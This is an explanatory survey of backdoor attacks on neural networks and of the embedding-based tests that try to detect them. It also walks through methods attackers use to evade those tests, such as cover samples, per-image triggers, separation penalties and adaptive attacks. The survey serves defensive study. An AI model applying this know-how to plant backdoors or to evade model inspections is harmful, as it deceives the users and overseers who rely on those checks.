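# Why similarity and distance tests miss backdoors in neural networks, and what has been proposed instead

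## What is a backdoor, and what does a similarity or distance test look for?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually picks a target class and wants the classifier to assign every picture with the trigger to that class, whatever else the picture shows.

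A standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to tell US stop signs, speed limits and warning signs apart. The researchers added pictures of stop signs to the training data that carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Physical objects can trigger backdoors in other driving systems too. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*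 (2025) describes a lane detector with a backdoor that a traffic cone activates from different angles and in four real driving scenes.

Two figures describe how strong an attack is. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class from the success rate. If they were included, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10% on a task with ten equally common classes.

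### What the attacker can touch

Some attackers can alter only part of the training data, but that is often enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and poisoned 150 of the 50,000 training images (0.3%). The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for an untouched network.

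Other attackers control the training. Many organisations download ready-made networks or pay someone else to train networks for them. Whoever runs the training can change the procedure as well as the data, for instance by adding a term to the training objective that makes the backdoor harder to spot.

An attacker who can edit the finished weights needs no poisoned data, so a defender who inspects the training set will find nothing wrong. Tajalli and colleagues test one such attack, DFBA, which writes the backdoor into a single channel of each layer and reached 100% success on all four of their datasets. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which flipping one bit of a stored model was enough to implant a backdoor.

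Someone has to show the trigger to the running model, however the backdoor got in. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The defender can therefore try to catch them in either the training data or the test data.

### The attacks that researchers test against

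A few attacks appear in nearly every evaluation. BadNets, described above, stamps a fixed patch on the picture. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern faintly into the picture instead of covering part of it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as the trigger, with no added pattern. In the paper's test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped pictures passed as genuine, compared with 8.7% of pictures with a patch.

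These three apply one trigger, or one warp, to every picture. The same two researchers, Nguyen and Tran, had dropped that restriction a year earlier in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). Their attack uses a second network to generate a separate trigger for each picture, and a trigger made for one picture does not work on another. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of pictures that carried their own trigger, and the model correctly classified 88.2% of pictures that carried a trigger made for a different picture.

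Two further attacks change which pictures the attacker poisons and how they are labelled. A clean-label attack, such as the one Turner and colleagues built, poisons only pictures whose labels look right to a person. Adding a patch to correctly labelled pictures mostly fails, because the network can learn the class from the picture's content without learning the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore make the content harder to classify. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents TaCT, a source-specific backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from certain original classes. TaCT relies on cover samples, which are training pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In one of the paper's models, the trigger made the network assign 97% of pictures from the chosen source class to the target class, but only 12.1% of pictures from other classes.

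### What the defender is testing, and with what

A sample-level test checks whether an input carries a trigger, while a model-level test checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor. According to *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues), sample-level tests run on the training data before training or on queries once the model is in use, and model-level tests usually run after training but before deployment. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for methods that look for a suspicious class, though a method that finds one has also identified the model as backdoored.

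The data a defender has depends largely on when they test. Someone who screens a training set has every poisoned image but doesn't know which ones they are. Someone who screens live queries may have a triggered input or may never receive one. Someone who tests the model itself generally has no triggered input. Any of them may also have a clean reference set, which is a small collection of trusted inputs. Tang and colleagues tried clean sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report from a detection contest, describes entrants who received the model and clean samples amounting to 1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues give their defender the model but no data.

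One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, or about 50 per class. A defender with only those images must use the 50 or so in each class to estimate how far from its class an image has to be to count as unusual.

### Measuring near and far

Most of the tests measure distances between embeddings instead of between pictures. An embedding is the vector of activations that a layer of the network produces for an input. Tang and colleagues, like many others, use the penultimate layer, whose output the last layer turns into class scores. Embeddings are useful for comparison because two photographs of different dogs can have similar embeddings even when they differ in nearly every pixel.

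Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors *a* and *b*:

√((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. It can disagree with Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart but have a cosine similarity of 1.

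Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, given the way that group spreads out. With μ for the group's mean and Σ for its covariance matrix, it is

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A point 5 units from the mean along the first axis is half a standard deviation away, which is unremarkable, but a point 5 units away along the second is five standard deviations away. Euclidean distance is 5 in both cases. To account for the difference, the defender must estimate Σ, and 50 pictures are far too few to do this reliably for one class when each embedding has hundreds of entries.

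Each of these measures produces a score, and the defender flags any input or model whose score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the test flags (or, for a model-level test, the share of clean models). The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of triggered inputs that it flags. If 10 of 10,000 queries carry a trigger, even a 5% false positive rate produces about 500 false alarms, along with at most 10 correct ones.

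AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

### Three comparisons and what each one predicts

The most common kind of test compares an input's embedding with the embeddings of the target class. A backdoored network may classify both a stop sign with a yellow-square trigger and a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit", but it relies on the square for the first and the number for the second. The test depends on the assumption, called latent separability, that the embeddings of these two kinds of input are therefore in different places. There is decent evidence for this in simple attacks. When Tang and colleagues pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, their backdoored models assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class,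 so the trigger alone was nearly always enough to produce that prediction. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the assumption for a range of existing attacks, then introduced new attacks that violate it.

Another test measures the distance from a clean input to the nearest point that the model assigns to the target class. If one small patch makes a backdoored model classify any picture as "speed limit", then that class should be unusually close to every input, while reaching an ordinary class should take a larger change. Neural Cleanse, an early and much-cited detector, works on this principle. It doesn't require a triggered input, so the approach suits model-level testing.

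Some models have no classes to compare with. An image encoder, for instance, outputs embeddings that other people use to build classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which someone publishes a compromised encoder and the classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. A defender can only compare the encoder's embeddings with one another. For the backdoor to work in a later classifier, triggered images should have similar embeddings whatever they show, so a tight cluster of embeddings from unrelated images would be suspicious.

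These predictions differ: a triggered input should be far from the clean members of its assigned class, a target class should be near everything else, and triggered inputs should be near each other. None of this follows from the definition of a backdoor, which concerns only what the model outputs. The attacker needs the triggered input to fall on the target class's side of the decision boundary, but it can fall anywhere on that side.

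Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. In one example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". Because the altered training pictures were still correctly labelled, it is hard to say whether a detector should flag them.

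### How much separation a test needs

A small calculation shows how much depends on the prediction being right. Suppose that a test scores each input by its distance from the centre of the target class, and that the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the mean for triggered inputs is *d* standard deviations higher. Real scores rarely fit these assumptions so neatly, but the same pattern holds.

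The defender accepts a false positive rate of 5%, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean. The test then catches a fraction Φ(d − 1.645) of the triggered inputs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

| Separation *d* (standard deviations) | Triggered inputs caught at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 0.998 |
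| 2 | 64% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.24 |

At a separation of 4, the test is close to perfect. At 1, it misses about three quarters of the triggered inputs, even though its AUROC of 0.76 might look respectable. At 0, it flags 5% of triggered inputs, which is the same as its false positive rate on clean ones.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a separation of 1, a test that catches 90% of triggered inputs also flags about 61% of clean ones. More clean data doesn't help once the threshold is accurate, because the two distributions themselves overlap. An attacker who knows which distance the defender measures can leave the trigger visible, as long as training reduces *d*.

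The last row shows the case where triggered inputs lie closer to the centre of the target class than its own clean members do, the opposite of what was predicted. A test that flags distant inputs then catches 0.4% of the triggered inputs, which is worse than picking inputs at random.

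## How do the standard tests compare an embedding with the target class?

The standard tests take the embeddings of all samples with the same label and check whether they form one group or two. In a poisoned "speed limit" class, one group would be the real signs and the other the mislabelled stop signs. Five tests appear often in the literature: Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering (both 2018), SCAn (2019), SPECTRE (2021) and Beatrix (2022). They differ mainly in how they test whether the gap between two groups is larger than the normal variation within a class.

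Early attacks made this fairly easy, because the trigger overrode almost everything else in the image. Tang and colleagues added a trigger to 200 images of traffic signs from a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trained network assigned 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class, even though only one class had carried the trigger in training. With 2,000 poisoned images from ten classes, the rate rose to 95.8%.

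The network learns the trigger so strongly because a stop sign with a yellow square still looks like a stop sign in every other respect, so the square's effect on the embedding has to outweigh that of everything else in the picture. Another explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary pictures. Nothing in training then pushes the poisoned and clean embeddings together. Under either explanation, the poisoned samples should form their own group.

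### Finding the direction of greatest spread

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that group along a single direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the embeddings R(x) of all samples with one label and subtracts their mean, R̄. A singular value decomposition then gives the unit vector v along which the centred embeddings spread out most. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto that vector:

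τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The test works because a small group of embeddings far from the rest increases the class's spread in that group's direction. In one experiment, adding poisoned car images labeled "cat" raised the largest singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The length of the class's mean embedding barely changed, from 89.4 to 89.7, so a defender who monitored only that length would have missed the poisoning.

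In Spectral Signatures, the defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples from every class, and retrains the network from scratch. The method requires no clean reference set, but it has no threshold that separates clean samples from poisoned ones, and it always discards some clean data. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the defender removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

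The test did well in its original experiments. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, and in 33 of 36 runs the test missed ten or fewer of them. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2% of those pictures. The two runs with the most missed images also had the two weakest backdoors, which fits the idea that the test detects a strong trigger signal. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to see whether more variety would hide the poisoned images. The test still removed every poisoned car image labeled "pets".

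*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models of source code. Every attack configuration in the paper had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that splits the class into two groups using the embeddings from the last hidden layer. Distances in very high-dimensional spaces are poor at distinguishing near points from far ones, so the method first reduces each embedding to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique for finding statistically independent directions in the data. The 2-means algorithm then places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, and adjusts the centres until the assignments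 stop changing.

2-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a rule for interpreting the result. One rule compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, whereas a poisoned class usually split into a large cluster of clean samples and a small cluster of poisoned ones. The defender flags any cluster smaller than the largest share of the class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

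Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a sample's average distance is *a* to its own cluster and *b* to the other, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest flagging a class whose average score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. But one class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, so no threshold could have distinguished the two cases.

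The most reliable rule also required the most computation. The defender retrains the network without a suspect cluster, then uses the new network to classify that cluster. It mostly gives clean samples the label they already had and poisoned samples the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of samples that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

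None of this requires trusted data, although a clean set helps in choosing a silhouette threshold. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of samples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. On US traffic signs and film reviews, accuracy was 100%. These were easy conditions, though, because poisoned samples made up between 10% and 33% of the affected class in nearly all of these tests, compared with about 3% in the CIFAR-10 attack with 150 poisoned images described above. The kind of trigger can also matter. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned embeddings do not separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

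### Using the other classes as a yardstick

A gap inside one class is easier to judge if the defender knows how much classes normally vary. SCAn gets this information from the other classes. Tang and colleagues treat an embedding *r* as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, which differs from picture to picture:

r = μ + e

In a photograph of a face, the identity is the person shown, and the variation includes pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. The defender can therefore estimate one covariance matrix, S, from clean pictures pooled across all classes, since no single class has enough of them.

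SCAn then fits two models to each class. One has a single centre, μ. The other has two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, and both groups have covariance S. To find the two groups, the algorithm starts with random assignments, estimates the centres, reassigns the samples and repeats until nothing changes. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two models, and its statistic comes down to

J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ) ]

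where the sum runs over the samples in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group to which a sample belongs. In other words, J is the total drop in squared Mahalanobis distance when the class gets two centres instead of one.

Two centres fit better than one even in a clean class, so a high J alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. SCAn therefore rescales J for the number of parameters, subtracts the median across all classes, and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median (multiplied by 1.4826 to put it on the same scale as a standard deviation). It flags a class if the result is above e², or about 7.39.

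Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to catch TaCT, their own source-specific attack. With 1,000 clean images and a detection rate of 95%, SCAn's false positive rate against TaCT was 0.15% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and 0% on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering's rates on the same attack were 77.5% and 21.1%, respectively. Against ordinary triggers that work on every class, both methods had no false positives. SCAn kept working when the clean set was only 0.3% of the whole dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

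SCAn needs enough poisoned samples to form a group. If the algorithm sorts *n* samples correctly and a share *p* of them is poisoned, J equals n·p(1 − p) times the squared Mahalanobis distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned groups. When few samples are poisoned, halving their number therefore roughly halves J. Tang and colleagues estimate that when SCAn screens live queries one at a time, it needs to see about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, and an attacker could do a lot of damage with those 50 attempts.

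### When ordinary variety hides the trigger

Spectral Signatures works only if the direction of greatest spread is the one that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. A formula in the appendix to Tran and colleagues helps to show when this is true. If a share *p* of the class is poisoned and the difference between the poisoned and clean means is Δ, the covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − p) Σ_clean + p Σ_poisoned + p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

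The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along Δ, where D is the length of Δ.

Suppose a class contains 150 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones. Then p is 150/5,150, or about 0.029, and the gap adds about 0.028 × D² to the variance along its direction. Suppose also that both groups have a variance of 1 along the gap and 2 along some direction at right angles to it, perhaps because the class includes both close-ups and distant shots. All other variances are 1.

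| Gap D (in standard deviations) | Variance added by the gap | Total variance along the gap | Largest variance elsewhere | Direction that Spectral Signatures uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.83 | 3.83 | 2 | The gap |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 | Close-ups versus distant shots |

When the gap D is 10, the test picks the right direction and the poisoned samples stand out. When D is 3, it scores every picture by how close the camera was, and poisoned samples score no higher than clean ones. The switch happens when D is just under 6.

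A defender who knew the right direction could use the gap of 3 standard deviations to catch about 91% of the poisoned samples at a 5% false positive rate, by the same calculation as in the table of separations above. The embeddings contain this evidence, but Spectral Signatures discards it in its projection. 2-means without the preliminary reduction to independent components would also fail here, because cutting the clean samples in half along the direction with variance 2 reduces the spread within clusters by about 1.27, while separating out the poisoned samples reduces it by only 0.25.

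Tran and colleagues prove that their test works if D² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. This guarantee covers only very large gaps, about 20 or more in this example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test can still succeed at a gap of 10.

SPECTRE deals with the problem by whitening the embeddings, rescaling them so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance of 2 falls to 1, while the variance along the gap stays at 1.25. With unlimited samples, the gap is again the direction of greatest spread, even at D = 3.

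For this to work, the defender has to whiten with the covariance of the clean samples alone. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class, including the poison, would set the variance to 1 in every direction and remove the extra 0.25. SPECTRE has no clean reference set, so it estimates the clean covariance with a robust estimator, which limits how far a small corrupted share of the data can distort the result. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for this step in a simplified setting.

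Real datasets are far from the large-sample limit. SPECTRE's tests on CIFAR-10 used embeddings with 4,096 dimensions and about 5,000 samples per class. In perfectly whitened data of that size, chance alone produces a direction with a measured variance of about (1 + √(4,096/5,150))², or 3.6, which is far above 1.25. Under the same standard theory for normally distributed data, the direction with the highest measured variance carries information about a gap of 3 only if there are fewer than about 330 dimensions.

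SPECTRE therefore begins by keeping only the *k* directions in which the class varies most. An additional procedure chooses *k*, because a value that is too small may discard the direction of the gap, and one that is too large leaves too few samples to estimate the covariance.

After whitening, SPECTRE scores each sample with a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The score adds up a sample's squared projections in all directions, rather than the one direction Spectral Signatures uses, and gives more weight to high-variance directions. It can therefore catch poisoned samples that lie in several directions. The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples from the suspected target class, again taking out 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples.

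The gain was largest when few images were poisoned. With 125 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones, a single-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 reached a success rate of 63%. Spectral Signatures failed to remove such backdoors when about 64 to 256 images were poisoned. It deleted clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than before. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images in that experiment.

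### Comparing how channels fire together

The tests so far mostly look for a difference between two means. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this leaves them weak against attacks that give each picture its own trigger, such as Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack. They also question the assumption in SCAn and SPECTRE that features are normally distributed. In their test of a network with such a backdoor, about 60% of the features were not.

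Beatrix, their alternative, compares how the channels of a layer fire together. A channel is a grid of activations that shows where in the picture the network detected a feature. Suppose two channels each cover only two positions. In one picture, both channels fire at the first position, with activations (1, 0) and (1, 0). In another, they fire at different positions, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each channel's average is 0.5 in both pictures, so an embedding made of averages would be the same for both. But the dot product of the two channels is 1 in the first picture and 0 in the second.

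A Gram matrix contains these dot products for every pair of channels. If the rows of *v* are the channels, the matrix is vvᵀ. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, in which it raises each activation to the power *p* before multiplying and takes the *p*-th root afterwards:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

Higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations. Detection stopped improving after the fourth order, so Ma and colleagues used orders 1 to 4 in most experiments.

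For a layer with 512 channels, that makes 525,312 different numbers per picture, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix from a few dozen images. Beatrix treats each number separately, using its median and median absolute deviation among clean pictures of the class. A value counts as normal if it is within 10 of these deviations of the median. A picture's score is the average amount by which its values fall outside their normal ranges, relative to the limits of those ranges. The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures, for example at the score that 95% of them stay below.

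Beatrix checks whether a whole class is infected by comparing the pictures it has flagged with those it has not. It uses a kernel test, which measures the difference between two sets of samples without assuming a particular distribution. The final threshold across classes is e², as in SCAn.

Beatrix needs a small amount of clean data from every class. Ma and colleagues used 30 images per class, but 8 were enough to identify the infected class. They compared the tests by F1 score, which combines the share of infected classes a test finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

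| Test | F1, same trigger on every picture | F1, different trigger for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% |

In these figures for German traffic signs, all three tests do well when every picture carries the same trigger, but only Beatrix does well when the trigger varies. Beatrix was less successful with text. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 75.2% of comments that each contained a different trigger sentence generated by a language model.

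### What the tests take for granted

All five tests rely on the samples with a given trigger gathering under one label. SCAn and Beatrix also compare each class with the others, so they require most classes to be clean. An attacker can violate this requirement by targeting many classes, but doing so lowers both the network's accuracy and the attack's success rate. When Tang and colleagues targeted more than half the classes in ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

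The clean samples also have to form one compact group. Natural subgroups in a clean class can resemble poisoning. In a face-recognition dataset, clean classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person got higher SCAn scores than other clean classes, but still scored far below infected classes.

The assumption most vulnerable to an attacker is that the poisoned samples form a distinct group. In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the training data to evade their test, but less than a year later Tang and colleagues published TaCT, an attack that does so.

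Finally, the two groups have to separate in the layer that the defender examines. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues reported results for an earlier layer because their test removed the most poisoned images there on average. They knew this because they had planted the poison themselves and could count the poisoned images that remained. A defender with a suspect dataset can't count them, which is one reason to try tests that follow an input through several layers.

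## Why can triggered inputs end up among clean ones?

To state precisely what the standard tests assume, let f(x) be the embedding of an input x. The training samples with label c then have the embeddings

H_c = { f(xᵢ) : yᵢ = c }

As Qi and colleagues state it, the latent separability assumption is that, after ordinary training on poisoned data, the poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the target class's set, while the samples in any other class's set form a single cluster. A defence that relies on this has to find the class with two clusters and then work out which samples belong to the poisoned one. An attack can succeed by making either step fail.

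Ordinary training doesn't require the clusters to separate. The last layer computes the score of class c as w_c · f(x) + b_c, and the network picks the class with the highest score. In a ten-class network, the target class's score has to exceed nine others, so the embedding of a triggered input has to satisfy nine inequalities. The network that Qi and colleagues used has embeddings with 64 entries, so at least 55 directions have no effect on the output, and triggered and clean inputs can differ or coincide along them.

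A well-known effect of training, called neural collapse, pulls triggered and clean inputs together. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the embeddings of each class gather around the class mean. Granziol (2026) argues in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that this must also apply to poisoned samples, since training treats a stop sign labeled "speed limit" like any other speed-limit sign. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, with 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger moved pictures from all nine other classes into a compact region near the target class. However, the region is near only relative to the distances between classes, and clustering tests are designed to detect a compact group beside the target class.

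### Why the groups usually separate

The two explanations discussed earlier were a dominant trigger signal and a separate shortcut. Tran and colleagues attributed the dominant signal to training, which favors amplifying anything that predicts the label well. A trigger that always comes with the same label predicts it perfectly.

To estimate how strong the trigger's signal has to be, suppose that the trigger adds the same vector Δ to every embedding, and that a clean stop sign's "stop" score exceeds its "speed limit" score by a margin m. The trigger changes the prediction only if (w_t − w_s) · Δ is greater than m, where w_t and w_s are the last layer's weights for "speed limit" and "stop". If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a trigger that works on 99% of stop signs has to shift the score difference by about 17, which pushes the average stop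 sign 7 points past the boundary. The embedding still contains whatever made the picture look like a stop sign, plus a large component that no clean speed-limit sign has.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied how such a trigger detector forms in a single artificial neuron that they could analyse exactly. The neuron adds a linear score to the square of the input's projection onto one direction. It barely responds to the trigger if that direction is fixed at random, but if the direction lines up with the trigger, the squared term becomes a dedicated trigger detector. When they trained the direction by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

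The detector makes small amounts of poison much more effective. If an attacker cuts the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100, keeping the same success rate takes a trigger about 3.2 times as strong with the detector, compared with 10 times as strong without it. In experiments on real images, including CIFAR-10, weaker triggers were enough for networks that learn their own features. The theory covers only two classes and normally distributed data, so it supports the dominant-signal explanation but doesn't prove it for deep networks.

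The shortcut explanation attributes the separation between poisoned and clean samples to the trigger's independence from the picture's ordinary content, rather than to the trigger's strength. A network can learn to detect a yellow square without having learned anything about traffic signs. Weakening the trigger's signal therefore won't hide the poisoned samples if the network still processes them through separate features. To mix the groups, an attack also has to make the network use the picture's ordinary content when it responds to the trigger.

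### What brings the groups together

Cover samples carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so a network that assigned every triggered picture to the target class would get all of them wrong. Training therefore penalises the network for letting the trigger override all other features, and for relying on the trigger alone, since it no longer determines the label. To fit both the poisoned samples and the cover samples, the network has to combine the trigger with other features of each picture, and the embedding then reflects both.

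In a source-specific backdoor such as TaCT, the cover samples come from classes that the trigger should not affect. The network learns a rule like "classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign, but classify any other sign with the square correctly". Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its two directions of greatest spread. The clean and poisoned samples formed two separate groups with an ordinary backdoor, but mixed together with TaCT.

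However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a gap that lies in another direction. Qi and colleagues trained the network with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training pictures, and found that TaCT's poisoned samples were still clearly separate from the clean ones. SPECTRE, which looks for unusual samples after evening out the normal variation within a class, removed all of them. It still removed at least 90% when the researchers used fewer poisoned samples and varied the triggers. One plausible reason is that TaCT's rule is consistent, though more complicated than an ordinary trigger's, so the network can learn one feature for "stop sign with a square" that every poisoned sample will have.

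Qi and colleagues instead kept the correct labels on randomly chosen triggered pictures from all classes. No simple rule then separates these cover samples from the poisoned ones, so the network has to rely on details of individual pictures.

An attacker can also vary the trigger from one poisoned sample to the next, which may scatter their embeddings instead of gathering them in one place. This doesn't always work. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack gives every picture its own trigger, yet its poisoned samples still formed a distinct cluster in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The network had apparently learned to map many different triggers to roughly the same place.

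Clean-label attacks can also reduce separation, because their poisoned images look like the target class. According to Abbasi and colleagues, some of these attacks place poisoned samples in or near the region that ordinary samples occupy. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of source and target classes, none of those were poisoned, while a random choice of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. A correct label isn't enough to hide a sample, though. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack forces the network to rely heavily on the trigger, and its poisoned samples separated clearly from clean ones in Qi and colleagues' tests.

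An attacker who controls the training can suppress the separation directly by penalising differences between triggered and clean embeddings. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) did this, as did several later groups. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Spectral Signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but a backdoor trained with such a penalty kept a success rate of 97.3%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a newer model-level detector on ten models with backdoors of this type. The original version detected none, and an improved version detected 40%.

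The penalty may not help the attacker if the defender trains the network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that steers clean and poisoned features into different branches of the network during training. The researchers tested it against samples that an attacker had optimised to have embeddings close to those of clean ones. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. According to the researchers, this kind of stealth depends on the attacker's training objective and largely disappears when someone trains a network without it.

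### Testing the assumption on CIFAR-10

That left open whether an attacker who can only alter training data could defeat the separation tests. In the ICLR 2023 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues tested this with two adaptive attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which combine cover samples with varied triggers. Both attacks also use weaker triggers in the training data than the one the attacker uses later. The full trigger can then activate the backdoor even though the cover samples have made the network less responsive to triggers.

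The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Each attack used 150 mislabelled poisoned samples, and the results are averages over three runs. The researchers ran each defence on networks trained with and without data augmentation and reported the better result, which favours the defender.

Qi and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores for the target class. They used the true groups of clean and poisoned samples, whereas Activation Clustering calculates the score for clusters it finds. A score of 0.47 means roughly that a sample's average distance to the other group is 1.9 times its average distance to the rest of its own group, while at 0.09 the ratio is about 1.1.

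| Attack | Attack success rate without a defence | Silhouette score | Poison removed by Spectral Signatures | By Activation Clustering | By SCAn | By SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
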